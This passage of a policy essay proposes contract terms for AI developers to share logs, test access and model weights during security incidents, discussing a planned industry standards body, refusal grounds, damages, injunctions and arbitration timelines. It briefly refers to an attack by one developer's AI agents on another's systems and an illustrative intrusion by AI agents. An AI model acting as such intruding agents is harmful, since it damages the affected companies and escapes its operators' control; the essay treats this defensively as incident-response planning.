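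A single multilateral contract avoids this. It is also easier to defend against a charge of favouritism if any developer that meets published conditions can join. But the duty tends to be only as strong as the most cautious signatory will accept, and every signatory may have to approve each change. Even the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, which makes sharing voluntary, took about a year to negotiate.

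Companies can instead join a body and promise to follow its rules, which the body can later change by vote. A member that wants to enforce a rule against another member then has to show that the two owe each other a duty. A court found such a duty in *Clarke v Dunraven* (1897). Yacht owners entering a race had each promised the organising club to obey its sailing rules, which required an owner who broke them to pay for all the damage. After the *Satanita* broke a rule and sank the *Valkyrie*, the House of Lords held that the owners had made a contract with one another by entering on those terms. The *Valkyrie*'s owner could therefore recover more than the limited sum a statute allowed. Developers' rules should state that members may enforce them against each other, so that this isn't left to a court to decide.

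### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body that could one day have such rules. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded organisation that would test the most powerful models before release. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American brokerage firms under government oversight. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, independent experts would hold most of the board seats, and developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. The three companies began working-group meetings in July, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026). On September 15 OpenAI confirmed the work, The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards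 body* (2026) reports.

*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) explains that the companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The White House then told them to agree on standards among themselves first, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, citing unnamed sources, reported that they were going ahead without the government and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. At the time, the companies had not settled the membership rules or decided whether the Authority would run tests itself. They do not appear to have announced a launch by early December.

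The reported plans don't cover sharing between developers. The Authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, certify auditors, and specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments. It might not pass incident reports on to other developers, but it could also write rules for the continuing exchange between companies, which the Frontier Model Forum treats separately from formal reporting. The Authority's work on the earlier commitments offers the best opening for sharing. Companies promised in 2023 and 2024 to "work toward information sharing", and the Authority could turn that promise into a rule specifying who must receive the information and by when.

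A private Authority would still need a way to enforce the rule. FINRA can fine or expel a firm, and expulsion usually puts the firm out of business because federal law requires most firms that trade securities for the public to belong. A developer expelled from the Authority could keep selling its models, unless large customers or insurers insisted on membership. The first round of assessments also isn't expected to include Meta or many developers of open-weight models. Cohere's chief executive has accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, and those labs would be more exposed to that accusation if they also decided who received urgent warnings.

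At the 2026 Black Hat security conference, the Open Secure AI Alliance presented another membership plan, a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange that would collect incident data in confidence. SecurityWeek reports that the alliance has grown to more than 120 organisations and names Hugging Face and Nvidia, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, among the project's leaders. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the exchange would also pass information to affected organisations. Members would have 72 hours to tell customers about a credible data exposure, four business days to report an incident to the exchange, and 30 days to publish a preliminary report. These deadlines suit learning from an attack better than stopping one. If a member had discovered the July attack on Saturday, July 11, its four business days would have ended on Thursday, July 16, three days after the attack.

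For now, the most practical agreement is probably one multilateral contract for incident data, with optional bilateral schedules for test access and weights. Most developers need similar information from an incident report, but few would trust every other signatory with their weights. If the Authority does launch, it could keep the emergency contact list and organise the audits.

### The agreement, clause by clause

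#### Parties

Each developer should sign through the company that controls its logs, accounts and weights. If that company has few assets, its parent should guarantee its promises.

The group also has to decide whom to admit. A small group of frontier developers would be easier to trust, and each member could offer the others something useful, but it would have excluded Hugging Face. Hosts and smaller developers could instead join as associates. They could request incident data about attacks on their own systems and would have to answer similar requests, but they would have no right to weights or test access.

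#### Trigger

A trigger that depends on a public declaration, like the one in the transformer programme, is hard to dispute, but it would exclude nearly every AI incident. Accepting a certificate from the requester's head of security would be much faster, though a company could use one to try to obtain a rival's secrets.

The group can limit that danger by asking for more evidence as the risk to the helper rises. To get logs, the requester would certify that it has reasonable grounds to connect the helper's systems or models with an attack. To get test access, it would need technical evidence that points to a particular model. To get weights, it would need an independent expert to agree that the question can't be answered with less risky access.

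#### Request form

A phone call should start the clock, with a written form to follow within four hours. Attackers have posed as defenders before, so the helper should call back on a number that the companies exchanged in advance. The form can fit on a page:

- when the attack began and whether it is continuing
- the evidence that points to the helper
- the logs, model version or copy the requester wants, and the covered use
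- who will receive it, and through which secure channel
- the signed certificate

A fixed request form lets the night staff act without interpreting a long letter. But the helping developer shouldn't be able to reject a request because a field that doesn't affect the first delivery was left blank.

#### Duty to respond

Members could promise to consider requests in good faith, to make reasonable efforts to help, or to deliver the requested resources. Lawyers will prefer one of the first two, which at least require a member to read the request. But a member asked for help could argue that a reasonable company waits for legal advice, and the attack would be over before a court ruled on that argument.

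For logs, a firm duty with short deadlines is better. The helper would have to answer within an hour and, within 12 hours, either deliver what the requester needs to stop the attack or refuse in writing. It might have 36 hours to provide test access. For weights, it could promise to obey the expert's decision, and members that accept more risk could also promise to keep a copy ready.

#### Permitted refusals

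An exception as broad as the one in the states' emergency compact would leave the requester with almost nothing to enforce, so a closed list is better. The helper could refuse if:

- a law or court order that it names forbids the transfer
- it is under attack itself and needs the same staff
- the requester hasn't provided the certificate
- the requester's receiving system isn't secure

The condition about the receiving system matters because intruders may still be reading the files of a company under attack. The helper should refuse only the affected part of the request and offer the closest safe alternative, such as sending the logs to the requester's outside investigators. A general worry about antitrust law shouldn't be on the list, because the lawyers can clear the standard exchange of logs when the companies sign the agreement.

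#### Cost

When one electric utility helps another, it charges the one that asked, which discourages frivolous requests. Charging would be unfair to a developer that asks for help with an attack by the helper's own agents. The contract could require the requester to pay set hourly rates, with a refund if an investigation traces the attack to the helper. In either case, the helper should provide the help first and bill for it later.

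#### Liability

A company will share faster if honest mistakes can't ruin it, so the contract can protect the helper when it sends incomplete or mistaken information in good faith. The contract should also protect the requester by excluding deliberate withholding from any cap on damages. This exclusion needs express wording. California law doesn't let a company limit its liability for wilfully injuring someone, but the California Supreme Court held in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025) that a company can generally limit what it owes for simply breaking a contract, even on purpose.

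The contract should leave open who pays for the original attack. Companies would take far longer to agree on that than on emergency help.

#### Security

Members could inspect each other's security, or they could all accept a certificate from one outside auditor. Inspections reveal more, but they give rivals a look at each other's systems. A single certificate is cheaper and exposes less, though a mistake by the auditor would affect every member. A certificate is probably adequate for sharing logs, but an owner of model weights will want its own inspection as well.

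#### Audit

A senior officer could certify each year that the company has kept its promises. This costs little, but it won't reveal a jailbreak report that the company failed to send. An outside auditor could look for such failures by checking a random sample of closed security files.

Suppose a company closed 200 files in a year and wrongly withheld ten of them. If the auditor reads 40 at random, the chance of finding at least one of the ten is about 90%. If the company withheld only one, the chance falls to 20%, so sampling is better at detecting repeated withholding than a single case. The auditor should also run unannounced drills and tell every member how long each company took to respond.

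#### Exit

A company will sign more readily if it can leave without notice, but then a developer close to a decisive lead could leave immediately. Requiring twelve months' notice would make that harder. A company that leaves should still have to answer requests about anything that happened before it left and keep protecting what it received.

#### Disputes

In Britain, either party to a construction contract has a statutory right to send a dispute to an adjudicator, who normally decides within 28 days. Both parties must follow the decision until a court or arbitrator rules otherwise. AI developers could set up a similar process for urgent disputes by appointing a small panel of experts in advance and giving whoever is on call 12 hours to decide. A company that lost would have to hand over the promised resources immediately, but could contest the decision afterwards.

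Disclosing logs can't be undone, so the expert should be able to limit disclosure to outside investigators while the companies argue. The contract also needs a governing law, a court or arbitration body for the final decision, and a clause that lets members ask a court for urgent orders in the meantime.

### One incident under three arrangements

This incident and its numbers are illustrative. At 6 a.m. on a Saturday, company A discovers AI agents in its systems and finds the name of one of company B's servers among their files. The agents cost A $200,000 an hour. They will stay for 72 more hours unless A gets B's logs, which would let A expel them four hours later.

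A also wants to test the model behind the agents to check that its repairs will stop the agents. In the extreme case, it wants a locked copy of the weights in a neutral data centre, because whoever set off the agents may still control B's machines and could tamper with any experiment there. A calls B and asks for all three resources at once.

| Hours needed | Pledge alone | Signed standing agreement | Access already set up |
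|---|---|---|---|
| Reach someone at B who can decide | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Settle terms and legal checks for logs | 30 | 2 | 1 |
| Extract, clean and send logs | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| **Logs arrive** | **44** | **11** | **3** |
| Settle terms and legal checks for tests | 96 | 2 | 1 |
| Restore the model and connect A's software | 30 | 30 | 1 |
| **Tests begin** | **132** | **33** | **3** |
| Settle terms or get the expert's decision on weights | 1,008 | 24 | 24 |
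| Prepare the data centre and open the locked copy | 336 | 336 | 7 |
| **Work on the weights begins** | **1,350** | **361** | **32** |

(The six hours or one hour to reach B count towards each total.)

With only a pledge, A spends Saturday morning looking for someone with authority. A may do best to ask B to stop the agents, since, according to BetaKit, the signatories of the Paris Call have promised to shut down systems when things go wrong. If B is willing to share logs too, its lawyers work on the terms until Sunday evening, and the logs arrive at 2 a.m. on Monday. A expels the agents at hour 48, after losing $9.6 million. It can't start testing until Thursday, and the weights take eight weeks.

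With a signed agreement, B's duty officer answers within the hour, and A has the logs by 5 p.m. on Saturday. A loses $3 million (15 × $200,000). Testing starts on Sunday afternoon, but the weights still take 15 days because nobody has prepared a data centre.

With access already set up, B sends the logs through a tested export tool, and A has them by 9 a.m. on Saturday. A expels the agents four hours later and loses $1.4 million. It can also test the model on Saturday morning and start work on the weights on Sunday afternoon.

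For logs, signing an agreement saves much more time than technical preparation does. For weights, preparation cuts the time from 15 days to 32 hours. A real company with only a pledge might be much faster than these figures suggest if its managers were determined to help. But even the slow figures for a pledge apply only if B wants to help, and a pledge leaves B free not to answer.

### What A can do if B refuses

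Suppose A and B have signed the agreement. B answers the phone but refuses to send the logs, because its lawyers fear the logs will show carelessness. None of the permitted grounds for refusal applies. The agents stay in A's systems for the full 72 hours.

#### Damages

Damages are meant to put A where it would have been if B had kept its promise. A would argue that it would then have expelled the agents at hour 15, and that B's refusal let them stay 57 hours longer, which cost A $11.4 million.

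B would question almost every part of that figure. It might argue that A's exhausted team would have needed 30 hours, not four, to use the logs. In that case, A would have expelled the agents at hour 41 even with the logs, and its loss would be 31 extra hours, or $6.2 million. B might also argue that A should have disconnected the affected servers sooner, because a claimant can't recover losses that it could reasonably have avoided.

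American courts require reasonable certainty about the amount of a loss, and both American and English courts limit damages to losses that were foreseeable when the companies signed. The English rule goes back to *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), in which a carrier that delivered a mill's broken crankshaft late didn't have to pay for the days the mill stood idle. The contract should therefore describe what a late delivery could cost. It also has to leave out the standard clause excluding lost profits, since those may be most of A's loss.

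A would find it even harder to prove a loss from not getting test access, because the tests might have revealed nothing, and A can't know without running them.

#### Agreed damages

A and B could set the sum in advance and avoid much of this argument. Suppose the contract makes B pay $200,000 for each hour it is late while an attack continues, and $10,000 an hour afterwards. The logs were due at hour 12. If B holds out until day 17, or hour 408, it owes

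(72 − 12) × $200,000 + (408 − 72) × $10,000 = $15.36 million.

The sum still can't be a punishment. In *Lake River v. Carborundum* (1985), a federal appeals court rejected a formula that would have given the claimant more than its loss no matter when the breach occurred. An hourly rate is safer than a flat sum because it rises with the delay. Members could also file a yearly estimate of what an hour of disruption would cost them, as evidence that the rate was reasonable. Under California's statute, a company that challenges an agreed sum in a commercial contract has to prove that the sum was unreasonable when the parties signed.

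English courts are more willing to enforce payments meant to deter a breach. In *ParkingEye v Beavis* (2015), a driver had to pay £85 for overstaying in a free car park by almost an hour. The parking company had suffered no direct loss, but the Supreme Court accepted that it had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces available. Developers' interest in getting prompt help during an attack is at least as legitimate.

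Even a valid clause might not change B's decision. If B's lawyers expect the logs to cost it $50 million in lawsuits, B may prefer to pay A $15 million. That reasoning is partly mistaken, because a court would probably make B produce the logs in those lawsuits anyway. Refusing to share them would mostly delay their release, and B would also have breached its contract.

#### Specific performance and injunctions

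A would rather have the logs than the money. A court can order specific performance if damages aren't an adequate substitute. During the 1970s fuel shortages, a federal court in Florida ordered Gulf Oil to keep supplying Eastern Air Lines with jet fuel under their contract. B's logs are even harder to replace than fuel, because no one else has them.

Test access requires B's staff to cooperate for weeks, and courts are reluctant to supervise ongoing work. In *Co-operative Insurance v Argyll* (1997), the House of Lords refused to order a supermarket to stay open for the rest of its lease, partly because the parties might keep returning to court over whether the store was being run properly. Handing over weights is a single act that needs no such supervision, but a court would hesitate to order it because the transfer couldn't be undone if B later won.

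A final order may take a year or more, so A would first ask for an injunction, a court order that can apply while the case continues. Before a trial, judges are more willing to stop a company from changing things than to make it do something new. A would therefore have a good chance of getting an order for B to preserve its logs, but a lower chance of getting one for B to send them immediately. A would be in a stronger position if it already had a working key to B's model, because it could then ask the court to stop B from switching the key off.

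The contract can help by stating that a refusal would cause harm that money can't repair. Delaware courts often accept such a clause as enough to establish that harm, though other courts may want evidence. In *Martin Marietta v. Vulcan* (2012), the clause helped a building-materials company whose rival had used confidential information the company shared with it to make a hostile takeover bid. The Delaware court blocked the bid for four months. That precedent is more useful to B than to A, because it shows what could happen to a recipient that misuses shared logs.

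#### Emergency arbitration

If the contract sends disputes to arbitration, choosing the arbitrators can take months, so many arbitration bodies appoint an emergency arbitrator for urgent orders. Under its 2021 rules, the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) normally appoints one within two days of receiving an application, which costs $40,000. The arbitrator then has 15 days from receiving the file to make an order, though the ICC can extend that deadline. Rules change, so companies should check the edition in force when they sign.

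Other bodies are faster. The Stockholm Chamber of Commerce aims to appoint an emergency arbitrator within 24 hours and gives the arbitrator five days to decide.

An arbitrator can't fine a company for contempt as a court can, so A may need a court's help if B ignores the order. In 2013, for example, a federal court in New York confirmed an emergency arbitrator's order that Yahoo continue moving its search advertising in Taiwan and Hong Kong to Microsoft's system, as their contract required. In England, the Arbitration Act 2025 lets courts enforce an emergency arbitrator's orders.

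#### Legal deadlines against a three-day attack

The table shows how long each route might have taken if Hugging Face had had a contract with OpenAI, had known on Saturday, July 11, that OpenAI's agents were responsible, and had been refused that day. The attack ended on Monday, July 13. SBS counts four days instead of three, which makes little difference.

| Route | Usual time | Likely date |
|---|---|---|
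| On-call expert under the contract | 12 hours | July 11 or 12 |
| Urgent order from an English duty judge | Hours, including at weekends | July 11 or 12, if the judge agrees to act |
| Urgent order from a California state court, with ordinary notice | The court day after notice | July 14 |
| Stockholm emergency arbitrator | Up to 6 days | July 17 |
| ICC emergency arbitrator | About 17 days | July 28 |
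| Damages after a trial or full arbitration | Often a year or more | 2027 or later |

California's courts normally require a company to notify its opponent by 10 a.m. on the court day before an urgent hearing. After a refusal on Saturday, Hugging Face could have given notice on Monday morning for a hearing on Tuesday. The court can shorten the notice period in exceptional circumstances, and an attack in progress might qualify. But a judge who acted over the weekend would probably start by ordering OpenAI to preserve the logs.

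Hugging Face didn't yet know whom to sue, so a duty to search records after a warning would have helped it more than any of these remedies.

Developers should therefore arrange the access so that it works without a new decision by the helper. B could continuously send encrypted security logs to a neutral holder, which would release the logs for the relevant hours to A when A files a valid certificate. B would have a short time to raise an objection with the on-call expert, and if it did nothing, A would get the logs. The same holder could store the test keys, and a neutral data centre could keep the locked copy.

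This has drawbacks even when nothing goes wrong. As with weights in escrow, the holder would be an attractive target and would need a split key. B would also lose some control over sensitive records, though it could limit the risk by storing only recent security logs and leaving out customers' conversations.

Legal remedies would then mainly discourage B from interfering. They would also let A recover some money afterwards, but a right to damages in 2028 would help A's engineers much less than having a working key on Saturday morning.

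### How strict a duty companies would sign

A strict duty may keep the most important companies from joining. A developer's lawyers would have to accept hourly damages, deadlines at night and at weekends, and the release of records that could help opponents in court. All six companies then in the Frontier Model Forum joined its voluntary agreement, but OpenAI and Anthropic have not confirmed a binding contract even for tests of models that anyone can already buy.

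A strict agreement can produce less sharing than a voluntary one if fewer companies sign it. In a hypothetical group of six companies, each can send reports to five others, which makes 30 sender-recipient pairs. If all six join a voluntary agreement and send 40% of the useful reports, that equals full sharing in 12 pairs. A strict agreement might raise the rate to 90%, but if only three companies sign, they form six pairs and the total is 5.4. With four it would be 10.8, so at least five would have to sign for the strict agreement to produce more sharing.

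The calculation treats all reports as equally valuable. This favours the voluntary agreement, because developers are most likely to hold back the logs a victim most needs. But strict terms can also reduce what there is to share, because some engineers will stop recording near misses if every record creates a legal duty.

Companies probably found the transformer programme's binding duty easier to accept because its trigger was narrow, and AI developers could likewise agree to only a few binding duties. Every member would have to answer emergency calls, search its records after a warning, preserve evidence and send the logs needed to stop an active attack. Reporting near misses could remain voluntary, and companies could add schedules to the agreement for sharing test access or model weights with rivals they trust.

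This would still commit developers to more than any of their public pledges does, and some might refuse. The others would at least find out before an attack, with time to prepare without the developers that refused.
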